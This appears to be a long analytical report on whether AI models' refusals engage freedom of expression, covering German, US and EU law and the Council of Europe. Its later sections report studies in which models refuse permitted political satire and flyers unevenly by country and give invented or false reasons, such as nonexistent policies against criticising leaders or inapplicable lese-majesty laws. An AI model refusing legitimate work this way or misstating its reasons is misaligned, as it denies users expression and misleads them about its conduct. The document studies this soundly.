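*Regulating Online Speech* (Kettemann and Klausa, 2021) identifies four interests that weighed in Facebook's favor. The company had a constitutional freedom to run its business, including an interest in a pleasant environment where it could collect data and sell advertising. It also had freedom of expression, which it exercised by writing rules for the network and by removing a post that broke them. Other users had an interest in respectful discussion. Finally, Facebook wanted to avoid liability for what people posted, which Kettemann and Klausa take to mean that some excessive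 blocking is acceptable.

The court held that Facebook may forbid speech that the criminal law allows, and may delete posts and block accounts to enforce the ban. Facebook needs an objective reason, so it may not arbitrarily single out particular political opinions. It must also tell users promptly when it has removed a post, warn them before it blocks an account, give the reason, let them respond, and then decide again. It must keep a deleted post until that process ends so that it can restore the post.

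Facebook's terms contained no such procedure, so the court held the clauses on deletion and blocking void and ordered Facebook to restore the posts. In the first user's case, it also barred Facebook from deleting the post or blocking her if she published it again. Facebook could in principle have enforced the same ban on hate speech against both users if its terms had promised them a hearing.

Facebook's lawyer said the prior hearing was completely impractical with hundreds of cases a day. The court answered that the effort was part of Facebook's business model and would not endanger it economically. The Munich appeal court applied the ruling in *Endurteil v. 14.12.2021* (OLG München, 2021) and treated the missing procedure as grounds for an order against a further block.

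A weakness of the procedure is that the company that made the first decision also decides the user's complaint. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages raised this as a point for discussion. It is unclear why a second decision by the same company should make an otherwise unfair clause fair. When the briefing appeared in April 2022, the Constitutional Court had not yet reviewed the judgments.

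### Two right-holders

In the Marques case, Angola could cite purposes such as public order, but it had no freedom of its own to weigh against his, so he won if it could not justify the restriction. When Facebook deletes a post, both the user and the company have rights. An order to restore the post limits the company's freedom, just as the deletion limited the user's, so the court must justify its order too.

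When two rights conflict, German judges look for "practical concordance", a solution that gives each right as much effect as the other allows. The Federal Court of Justice said that if it considered only the user's freedom of expression, it would in effect bind Facebook like a state and ignore the company's rights.

A private firm can rely on some reasons that a government cannot. Facebook could argue that coarse language puts off advertisers, and the court counted this in the company's favour. A government that banned coarse language to please advertisers would fail the Article 19 test. The court also did not have to ask whether a warning label would have been enough for either post, a question a government would have had to answer.

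A company's rights come from national constitutions and European law rather than the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee regards only individuals as holding Covenant rights, so a company cannot complain to it that a state has silenced the company. Germany's Basic Law protected the football club's property and Facebook's freedom of business and expression, and Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business.

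None of these rights is absolute. In the stadium case, the judges noted that under German law property carries a responsibility towards the public. But applying the Article 19 test to a company unchanged, as Kaye's formula seems to do, leaves out the company's own rights, and that omission needs a justification. A voluntary commitment is one justification, since a company can choose not to use its freedom, but a court that imposes the test would need a different one.

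### The company as an editor

American judges share the German view that a platform expresses itself when it removes posts, but they draw a very different conclusion, that a law giving users a claim against a private network may violate the network's freedom of speech. The First Amendment itself gives users no such claim because it restrains only government.

Florida and Texas passed laws of this kind in 2021. Texas forbade large platforms to remove, demote or label posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. Both states also required platforms to explain individual decisions to users. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, and another industry group challenged the laws in their entirety. One federal appeals court blocked Florida's law, while another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation was not speech.

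In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed to set aside both lower-court decisions and send the cases back. Someone who challenges a whole law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and had not considered how the laws would affect direct messages or other services.

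Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless gave the lower courts firm guidance on those two feeds. She relied on earlier cases in which the court had protected a newspaper from having to print politicians' replies and parade organisers from having to admit a group whose message they rejected. On her reading, whoever selects and arranges other people's speech produces an expressive work, even if they accept almost everything or no reader would attribute each post to the platform. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as bias against conservatives, and Kagan replied that a state may not change private speech to achieve a better balance of views. She suggested competition law as one permissible way to widen access to information.

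German courts weigh the platform's freedom of expression against other interests, and can order the company to restore a post it has handled unfairly. In the United States, under the majority's reasoning, any law meant to make a platform carry a different mix of opinions violates the platform's freedom of expression, even if the platform dominates its market.

Germany and the United States may be closer on procedure. The appeals court in the Florida case thought a duty to explain millions of decisions a day would probably deter platforms from moderating. The court in the Texas case thought platforms would only need to expand their existing complaint systems. The Supreme Court told both courts to ask, service by service, whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression. American law could therefore still require platforms to give reasons, as German law does, though an American order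 to restore a post looks doubtful.

EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, reads the decision narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, emphasising that the justices wanted courts to consider each practice separately. Parts of the opinions support this reading. Only five justices joined the part that applied the principles to the feeds, and Justice Clarence Thomas called that discussion unnecessary. The majority also said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own.

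Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, thought the First Amendment would protect people's decision to exclude a political view and write an algorithm to do it. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice at all if the owners tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and a language model determines what that means. She left open this question, which matters for AI companies because much of what a model refuses comes from training, and no employee decides on the particular request.

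### Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has written a form of horizontal application into legislation. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires intermediary services, such as social networks and web hosts, to set out in clear language any restrictions they place on information that users provide. Article 14(4) requires them to apply and enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the rights and legitimate interests of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression under the EU Charter.

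The Act's requirements partly resemble the Article 19 test. They explicitly include proportionality, and the demand for clear terms partly serves the purpose of the legality requirement. But the Act has no closed list of legitimate aims, so a platform may ban nudity or political advertising for commercial reasons. The "legitimate interests of all parties" include the platform's own, so these are weighed against its users' interests, as in the German cases.

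The paragraph also leaves unclear how far it covers the content of the rules. It mentions applying and enforcing restrictions, so read literally, it could allow a platform to write a very broad rule and satisfy the Act by enforcing it evenly. Recital 47, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds "designing" and refers to the UN Guiding Principles. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create duties by themselves. João Pedro Quintais, Naomi Appelman and Ronan Ó Fathaigh concluded in *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* (2023) that Article 14 makes indirect horizontal effect between platforms and users possible in principle, but that much depends on how courts and regulators spell out what the article requires.

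In an early judgment from July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a researcher whose account X had made harder to find without telling him. The court relied mainly on rules more concrete than the duty to have "due regard" for freedom of expression. It found that X had breached its contract with Mekić, as well as the Digital Services Act's separate duties to give reasons for a restriction and to offer users a usable point of contact. A judge can check fairly easily whether a company sent an explanation. "Due regard" is harder to enforce, because a platform can say that it considered the user's rights and found other interests more important.

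### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Digital Services Act has no category for chatbots, so its application depends on what a service does. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A social network easily fits this definition, but a chatbot fits it badly because the company's own model generates the answers. Article 14 has the same limitation, since it concerns restrictions on information that users provide. A filter that blocks a user's prompt might just fall within the article, if the service is an intermediary at all. A model that declines to write a poem the user asked for has not restricted anything the user provided, except in a strained sense.

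The Act applies more clearly to chatbots that search the web, because it defines a search engine as a service that takes queries and returns results in any format. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a very large search engine. By the end of that year the Commission was examining whether to designate ChatGPT. Designation would require the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to freedom of expression. The company would then have to study its refusals as a whole, but the poet would not gain a right to a particular answer.

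The Act also applies to a social network with a built-in chatbot. If a user posts a poem the chatbot wrote and the network deletes it, Article 14(4) covers the deletion as it would for any other post. An AI company that offers its model through a separate website or app may therefore have fewer duties under the Act than a social network does for the same poem.

### The Framework Convention on AI

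The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law creates obligations for states, as the Covenant does. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign.

Article 3 of the convention requires states to apply it to the use of AI by public authorities and by private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take other suitable measures, and it must declare which it has chosen. Negotiators reached this compromise after a long dispute about whether the convention should cover private companies at all.

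A country could therefore join the convention and still let voluntary standards govern an AI company's refusals, provided it could present those standards as an adequate response to the risk. The convention contains no Article 19 test for companies and creates no body to which the poet could complain. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

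### Bans and refusals

The German rules apply most easily to an AI company when it closes an account. Usage policies are standard terms, which section 307 of the Civil Code covers whether or not the company dominates its market. A chatbot open to everyone who signs up also resembles the stadium, whose organiser admitted people without choosing among them. A German court could reasonably ask the company to name the breach, hear the user and reconsider, as the court in the Facebook case did. It is less clear how much weight the user's interest would carry. Losing Facebook cut people off from discussions they could not join elsewhere, but losing one chatbot may harm users much less, unless they need it for work or school.

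A refusal is further from the cases these courts decided. The judges who ruled against Facebook could order it to restore an existing post. The poet has no post, so a similar order would require the company to make its model write something new. That would restrict the company's freedom more than requiring it to host a stranger's opinion, and an American court might regard it as compelled speech if a model's output counts as the company's expression. A German court would have milder options, such as letting the company refuse political satire but requiring it to tell the poet that it refused because of a rule, not a lack of ability. Even that order would assume that the poet's freedom of expression includes an interest in what the model writes for him, which none of these courts had to decide.

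## Whether a model's refusal engages anyone's freedom of expression

The Article 19 test applies only to an interference, meaning an act that limits someone's freedom of expression. Angola interfered with Marques's freedom when it jailed him over his articles. If a model's refusal to write a poem limits nobody's freedom, the company does not have to show that its rule was clear or its aim legitimate.

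### Whose freedom could be at stake

A model has no freedom of expression. Khan and her counterparts at the OSCE and elsewhere affirmed in their 2025 joint declaration that artificial intelligence cannot claim human rights. A company that trains its model to avoid politics therefore does not censor the model.

The company may well have freedom of expression, but it does not limit that freedom by following its own rules. An order from a court or legislature to publish something would engage that freedom.

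That leaves the model's users and the people who would read the result. The poet wants to use the model as a writing tool to tell the public what he thinks of the president, so a refusal engages his freedom to impart ideas. It also engages his potential readers' freedom to receive the poem. If a student asks the same model how the president came to power, a refusal engages her freedom to seek and receive information.

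The readers' claim is the weakest. They would have to show that the poem would have reached them, and the poet can still write another. Readers share an interest in variety. The Council of Europe cites experiments in which people who developed ideas with a model's help did better individually, but the variety of ideas across the group fell, in one case by 41%. That loss came from people using models, not from refusals, and no reader could trace it to a particular decision. A government can take account of it in media policy, but a test of whether one restriction was necessary is poorly suited to addressing it.

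### The case against an interference

The company's refusal does not stop the poet from expressing his opinion of the president. He can write the poem himself, ask a friend to write it, or try another company's model. Police arrested Marques, by contrast, because of what he had written, and he would not have avoided arrest by publishing it in a different newspaper.

Failing to help someone speak is also different from stopping them. Freedom of expression bars others from silencing a speaker but does not normally require them to write the speech, just as the right to marry does not require anyone to accept a proposal. If every failure to help were an interference, a calculator would interfere with a poet's freedom because it cannot write poems.

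Human rights law does sometimes require help. The UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 19 as including a right of access to information that public bodies hold, so a ministry can violate it by failing to release a report. The Committee says this right may extend to other organisations when they carry out public functions. If an AI company ran a benefits office's helpline, the right might cover its model's refusal to explain who qualifies for a payment. This exception does not apply to the poet, because he is not asking for a public record.

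Whether the company has withheld help or taken something away depends on the comparison. The poet is no worse off than if the company had never launched a chatbot, but he would have his poem if it had launched the same chatbot without a rule against mocking politicians. The company's defenders will prefer the first comparison and its critics the second, and how companies build models does not settle which to use. A separate filter that deletes a finished poem seems to take something away, because the poem briefly existed on the company's computers. A refusal that comes from post-training is harder to describe that way, because the training that taught the model to decline some requests also taught it to follow instructions. Without that training, there would be no usable assistant to compare with.

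The first comparison becomes weaker as people come to depend on these products. A journalist who has written for twenty years can go back to writing without an assistant, but a pupil who has never drafted an essay without one cannot, nor can an employee whose firm has scrapped the older tools. The argument that a refusal does not interfere with freedom of expression is therefore strong when the product is optional and weaker when it has displaced the alternatives.

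### Pens, ghostwriters and search engines

People who disagree about refusals often compare the model to different things. If a manufacturer sold a pen that would not write the president's name, its buyers would rightly feel that the manufacturer was meddling with what they wrote, even if they could easily buy an ordinary pen elsewhere. The manufacturer has no obvious stake in the words, because a pen contributes none of them. A model can contribute a great deal, including the rhymes, the jokes and often the argument, but the amount varies with the task. If a poet has finished a satire and only wants it translated or checked for spelling, the model is close to a pen, and a refusal is hard to defend as a mere lack of help.

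A ghostwriter contributes as much to a text as a model does, and nobody thinks she violates a client's freedom of expression by turning down a job. She has a conscience and a reputation to protect, and forcing her to write against her beliefs would violate her own freedom. A model has no beliefs that anyone could force it to write against. The company's managers do have beliefs, but they don't write the text and will probably never hear of the request. The company can fairly cite its reputation as a reason for refusing, but not conscience.

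A commercial printer reproduces other people's words for a fee, usually without endorsing them. If one of a town's ten printers rejects a candidate's leaflet, she loses an afternoon finding another, but if the town has only one printer, the rejection could lose her the election. The printer does the same thing in both cases, which suggests that the number of alternatives affects how serious a refusal is, and perhaps whether it should be called an interference at all.

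When someone is seeking information, a model that refuses is better compared to a librarian. A medical library does not wrong its readers by holding no poetry. But a librarian who dislikes a book the library holds and tells a reader that it doesn't exist obstructs the reader's search, and the lie makes the reader less likely to look elsewhere. Article 19 would apply directly in a public library, because the state employs the librarian.

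A search engine is the closest comparison to an AI model in scale and ownership. A private company runs it automatically for millions of people and decides which pages they are likely to see. If the company drops a page from the results, the page still exists, but few people will find it. A model that answers questions has a similar influence but leaves less evidence, because the user receives a finished answer with no list of what it omitted.

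None of these comparisons fits the model as a whole, because the same model can correct spelling, draft poems and answer questions in a single conversation. It makes more sense to ask which comparison fits a particular task than to choose one for every task.

### A stand outside a shopping mall

The leading European ruling on speech and private property is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003). In 1998 Eileen Appleby and other residents of Washington, a town in north-east England, were campaigning against a college's plan to build on the only community playing field near the town centre. The centre was a shopping mall, the Galleries, which a public development corporation had built and then sold to a private company, Postel. When Appleby set up stands at the entrance to collect signatures, Postel's guards stopped her. The manager said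 the owner was strictly neutral on political and religious issues. Postel had admitted the Salvation Army, an anti-smoking campaign and British Gas, and in 2001 it let the local council use the mall to consult residents about how the council should be led.

Six of the seven judges found no violation of Article 10 of the European Convention, the counterpart of Article 19. They held that freedom of expression does not include "any freedom of forum", so it does not entitle people to speak wherever they would reach the largest audience. A state might have to limit an owner's property rights if a ban prevented "any effective exercise" of the freedom or destroyed its essence, as could happen in a town entirely owned by one company. Washington was not such a town, and its residents could still use public footpaths, knock on doors and approach the local press. They had collected 3,200 letters, and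 the judges considered it speculation that access to the mall would have brought in more.

Judge Rait Maruste dissented. He thought a government could not escape responsibility for a public gathering place by selling it, and that the residents could expect the same access as the other groups.

The poet would lose easily under the majority's standard, since he has even more alternatives than Appleby had. But the judges still called the ban by Postel, a private owner, a restriction on the residents' freedom of expression. They asked whether the state had a duty to protect the residents from "interference by others", and decided that it did not, because the residents had other ways to be heard and the owner's property rights also counted. The ruling therefore limits what a government must do about a refusal, but it has much less bearing on a company that has voluntarily promised to respect Article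 19.

The mall is also an imperfect comparison for a chatbot. Postel controlled access to passers-by, while a chatbot provides no audience, so the poet can still address everyone he could before. But an AI company has influence over the text itself, and Postel had none over what the residents wrote on their posters.

De Naeyer (2025) writes in *Bye, Bye, Appleby?* that *Appleby* is still the main authority on what users can demand of online platforms. The European Court of Human Rights could have revisited it in *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025). YouTube had suspended Tsargrad TV, a channel whose owner was under sanctions for financing Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine. Russian courts ordered Google to restore the account and imposed a penalty that doubled every week, and copycat claims eventually exceeded 16 trillion dollars. The European judges held that Russia had violated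 Google's freedom to decide what to host. They focused on the size of the penalties and did not say what an ordinary user might fairly ask of YouTube.

Judge Darian Pavli agreed with the outcome but wrote separately to object to that silence. He argued that the *Appleby* principles do not suit the internet, because large platforms are in the information business and it is much harder to judge online whether speakers have alternatives. He left open whether platforms resemble public spaces that everybody must be able to enter, but thought states have good reason to require at least basic procedural safeguards against arbitrary exclusion. Luigi Muraca, a legal scholar at the University of Bologna, warns that in a democratic country the majority's reasoning could make it harder to protect users from a platform's abuses.

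Pavli was writing about platforms that carry users' posts to an audience. His point about the information business applies at least as well to an AI company, but his worry about exclusion from public debate applies mainly to people who depend on the company's model to take part in that debate.

### Why a refusal might still count

The wording of Article 19 helps users more than that of Article 10. The European article protects receiving and imparting information "without interference by public authority". The second paragraph of Article 19 does not mention public authorities, adds a freedom to seek information, and covers any medium a person chooses. A student who questions a model about the president is seeking information in the ordinary sense, and the poet has chosen the model as his medium.

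This shows that the right covers what they are doing, but not that the company must help them do it, just as a person who chooses television as a medium has no claim to airtime. Two facts about AI models make the refusal more than an ordinary failure to help.

One is that many products can run on the same model. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that a single model may power its developer's chatbot, a bank's customer service, a coding assistant and an independent developer's creative-writing app. A business that builds on the model can add restrictions but may find it hard to remove those that the developer trained in. If the model won't criticise a government, the poet may try three apps and be refused by all of them, without knowing that they share a model. The alternatives that counted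 against Appleby were really separate, since Postel did not own the footpaths in Washington.

The other is that the company's measures act on the content of what people want to say. The Council of Europe regards filtering as a possible form of content moderation or even censorship. In its guidance note, it even says that tuning guardrails and filters, and aligning a model with human preferences, can cause "unjustified interference with the right to freedom of expression". It is most concerned about companies that control the underlying model, the assistant and the finished product, because such a company can decide alone what very many people can write and read.

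A Council of Europe committee on media and information adopted the note as guidance for governments, and it does not bind courts. The note also acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI. The committee uses "interference" loosely, since Article 10 protects people from interference by public authorities. Still, an intergovernmental body has described a private company's safeguards in the test's terms, which the 2025 joint declaration largely avoids doing in its advice to companies.

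### When a text is the user's own expression

The poet's claim is stronger if the poem would have been his expression and not just a product he ordered. The Council of Europe says it is still debated whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as other human expression, and proposes four considerations in its note.

Four factors are relevant to whether a model's refusal engages anyone's freedom of expression. The first is how far a person was in control, as opposed to an automated system or an AI agent acting alone. The second is how the developers designed the model at each stage and why, including what effect they intended on free expression. The third is the substance of what the person is conveying, given that the output draws on both the prompt and earlier texts by other people. The fourth is how closely the output follows the person's original intention.

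Suppose the poet lists the president's broken promises, asks for mocking couplets in the style of a nursery rhyme, and rewrites the third verse himself. He is in control, the grievances are his, and the poem does what he intended. It would be odd to give it less protection than a poem he had written with a rhyming dictionary. Someone who types "write something funny" and publishes the result unread has a much weaker claim to protection, and an agent that posts ten thousand poems a day on a schedule may not be expressing anyone's ideas.

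The committee drew up these considerations for existing text. An open refusal produces no text, so they can only be applied to the request. A detailed request would count as the beginning of the poet's expression, which the company has declined to complete, while a vague one would be closer to an order for a product.

The Council of Europe's criteria fit a changed task better than a refusal. If the poet asks for satire and the model writes a gentle poem about the burdens of office, the text departs from his intention because of a choice the company made. Under the criteria, the gentle poem is less his expression than the satire he asked for. If he publishes it anyway, readers will take an opinion softened by the company's training as his own.

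### The American argument about output

American lawyers are divided over whether a model's output is speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson were inclined to think that the First Amendment protects it, mainly because users have a right to read the output and to create their own speech with it. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argued that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model answers. He reasoned that developers build a model to produce almost any statement, so a given answer does not express their views, and that the answer is no more the user's speech than another person's answer would be.

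Salib's argument is convincing for the student, who doesn't know what the answer will be, but less convincing for the poet who dictated the grievances and the rhyme scheme. Both cases are different under Article 19, because the freedom to seek and receive covers information and ideas of all kinds and does not obviously require a speaker. For example, a government that blocked access to temperature readings from an automatic weather station would be restricting information, even though the readings express nobody's opinion.

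A federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which offers role-playing chatbots, over her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Garcia answered that speech requires an intention to convey a message, which a machine doesn't have, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway found that the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2025). She was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, but she held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive it, according to a news report carried by Middle Tennessee State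 University.

The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her order. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts her order with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case decided the same month as the order. The judge in *Walters* treated ChatGPT's output much like a publisher's words.

Conway recognised customers' right to receive speech when the company invoked it as a defence against a lawsuit. Nothing in her order lets a customer whom a model refuses assert that right against the company, which the First Amendment does not restrain. The American cases therefore support the idea that users have an interest in what a model writes, but they do not settle whether the company owes users anything.

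A refusal that looks private may also result partly from government action. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, cites a count of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers and predicts that companies will close off whole subjects to avoid losing such cases. Under a 1964 US Supreme Court ruling, a court exercises state power when it awards damages for speech, even in a suit between private parties. If the company refuses the poem because the president might sue, part of the restriction comes from the country's defamation law, and Article 19 applies to that law in the usual way. The company is still responsible for any caution beyond what the law requires.

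Sometimes a legislature requires a model to refuse. Minnesota banned AI tools from turning photographs of real people into fake nudes, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, challenged the ban as a limit on free speech. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban in October 2026, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Under the Covenant, the state would have to justify such a law, and it would have a strong case because the law protects the rights of the people in the photographs.

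### From a bank's chatbot to a closed account

A bank's chatbot that declines to write the poem does not interfere with anyone's freedom of expression. The bank offered help with accounts and mortgages, so the user had no reason to expect a poem, and the chatbot would also have declined to write a love poem or a soup recipe. It could interfere if it explained one party's plans for mortgage relief but declined to discuss another's, because the bank would then be treating opinions on the same subject differently.

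When a general assistant refuses to criticise a politician, the refusal is best treated as an interference with the user's freedom of expression. The developer offers the assistant for writing about almost anything, and the refusal depends on what the user wants to say. International law gives political criticism particularly strong protection, and the Oversight Board found that several leading models refused such criticism more often for some governments than for others. The interference is usually mild, since the user knows that the assistant has refused and can try elsewhere. A state would rarely have to step in under *Appleby*, but a company that has adopted Article 19 as its standard should be ready to justify the refusal.

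A model's explanation for refusing can discourage the user further. The Oversight Board saw models refuse to write flyers criticising leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, and then write the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board warns that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable. A user who believes this false explanation may conclude that every assistant has such a policy and give up.

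The silently slanted answer may be more serious than either. If the student asks how the president came to power and the model leaves out the disputed election, she has no reason to look elsewhere, as she would after a refusal. The Council of Europe cites experiments in which models shifted people's political opinions without their noticing. The joint declaration treats non-consensual manipulation by AI as an intrusion on the freedom to form opinions, which Article 19 protects absolutely. If the slant amounts to such manipulation, no legitimate aim can justify it, so the necessity test does not apply.

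An omission from a model's answer should count as an interference with the freedom to receive information only when it is part of deliberate or systematic manipulation. Every short answer leaves something out, and a newspaper may slant its history of a presidency without violating anyone's rights. But readers generally know a newspaper's politics, while a company may present its assistant as neutral. An omission interferes with the user's freedom to receive information when it follows from a rule the company has hidden. An omission caused by sparse training data is harder to classify because the company may not have chosen it, but the company's due diligence should still cover it.

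A ban from a general assistant is the clearest interference of the four because it cuts the user off from every later use, whether that is a satire, a letter to a landlord or a question about medicine. The user can also lose a long history of conversations, which the Council of Europe says people cannot yet easily move to a competing service. A ban for fraud interferes with the user's freedom as much as a ban for satire does, but it is far easier for the company to justify. A banned user can prove the ban because the account no longer opens, while the student has an answer that looks complete and would need to compare it with many others to discover that the election was missing.

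## What commercial models refuse, measured against free-expression standards

The student would have to compare her answer with many others to discover that it left out the disputed election. Researchers can do this more easily. They send models the same request many times, changing one detail, such as the country, and count how often each model refuses.

### Flyers and poems about ten governments

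The most direct evidence on political criticism comes from the Oversight Board's July 2026 study. The study included one of Meta's models, and Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026 the researchers sent requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place the researchers chose four targets: a named leader, a public office such as "the King", a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

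The researchers wrote seven request templates. Two asked for criticism of the target, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target was doing a good job, whether it deserved support, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. Another asked for theoretical justifications of violence against the target, and the last asked for a satirical poem that depicted or endorsed such violence. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, they sent each one five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a response, and the others failed for technical reasons.

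On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. They refused 41% of requests for opinions in each group, and nearly all requests involving violence (94% for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones). The gap therefore appeared only in requests for help with peaceful criticism.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and poems:

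| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

One Google model had no gap and another had one of the widest, so the technology does not make a gap inevitable. Nearly every model that refused anything was also less likely to write the flyer than the poem. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave possible use in protests as a reason. Under human rights law, that use counts in favor of allowing the flyer, because a protest flyer involves freedom of assembly as well as freedom of expression.

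The refusal figures depend on what counts as a refusal. The Board counted evasions as refusals, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism in it, or an answer that gave both sides when the user had asked for yes or no. Reviewers labelled 1,090 responses by hand, and the researchers used the labelled responses to build an automatic classifier for each template. On a separate sample of 390 responses, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. The errors followed no pattern by model or country, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. But the broad definition inflates the figure for opinions, because many users would be content with an answer that set out both sides.

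The comparison is also less precise than the large number of responses may suggest, because it covers only ten places, which the Board chose for their laws and not at random. Taiwan, which protects free speech well, is an exception to the pattern. It had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries, and Anthropic's two models refused most often. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the models may be reacting to how contentious a subject is as well as to what local law forbids.

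### Rules that did not exist

Some models cited policies against criticising leaders that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman or King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, at times adding that it wrote no such material about any political leader. It refused four of the five flyers against President Erdoğan of Turkey and said the same applied to politicians of every country. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five flyers against Xi, calling itself a neutral assistant that does not attack world leaders, but it too wrote every flyer against Trump and Charles.

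With five attempts per leader, a difference between three and four refusals means little, but a difference between none and five is harder to attribute to chance, especially when it recurs in models from several companies.

Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited a real law that did not apply. It refused to write a flyer against the Thai king, saying it could not violate lese-majesty laws, although the request came from Australia and the computers running the model were mostly in the United States. The UN Human Rights Committee has criticised laws of this kind. A protester in Australia could therefore face a restriction that even Thailand would struggle to justify under Article 19.

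Models also give doubtful reasons for refusing when the subject is not a political leader. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles word for word. The articles covered 421 social issues, from gun policy to religion. In about 70% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 mentioned the length of the text. It gave that reason for not repeating an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. OpenAI's models sometimes cited copyright as well, although Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy its articles with attribution.

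A model generates its explanation for a refusal the same way it generates the rest of its text, by producing words that are likely to follow. The explanation can sound like company policy even if nobody at the company wrote such a policy.

### What models say about governments and rights

Models' answers can differ between governments even when their refusal rates are equal. When models did give the Oversight Board an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments than the restrictive ones, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The second result seems to come partly from concern for the user. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 responses that said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, compared with 12% of the 145 such responses about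 permissive governments. However, both DeepSeek models advised against protest every time they answered about a Chinese target.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models whether restrictions on rights were justified. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right from the Universal Declaration, and translated them into eight languages, for 1,152 in total. They scored each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The models accepted minor limits more readily than severe ones, roughly in line with a proportionality test. They also accepted more limits in a natural disaster than during civil unrest.

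But the models' answers changed with the prompt's language and instructions, which should not matter. For the same scenarios, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 2.27 by default and close to 5 when the researchers told it to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4 under the same instruction. The scores are approximate because another model, GPT-4.1, assigned them, and the two human reviewers who checked a sample gave the same score only 56% of the time, though they were within one point of each other in 95% of cases.

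The study measures what models endorse, but a model could endorse a ban on satire and still write the poet's satire. The results matter more for a company that lets a model decide which restrictions are necessary, since the decision might depend on the user's language. The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused more than half the time.

### Where the gap could come from

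The Oversight Board examined only outputs, so it could not say why the models treated countries differently. It suggests that weak associations in the training data might explain some of the differences, and that post-training is more likely to have caused the more consistent ones. Companies may also have restricted some subjects deliberately.

The researchers tested the models only in English, through the programming interfaces that businesses use, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off. A consumer app may have its own filters and system instructions, and a user in Bangkok writing in Thai might get different answers. The results are also for particular versions from March 2026, and companies replace their models often.

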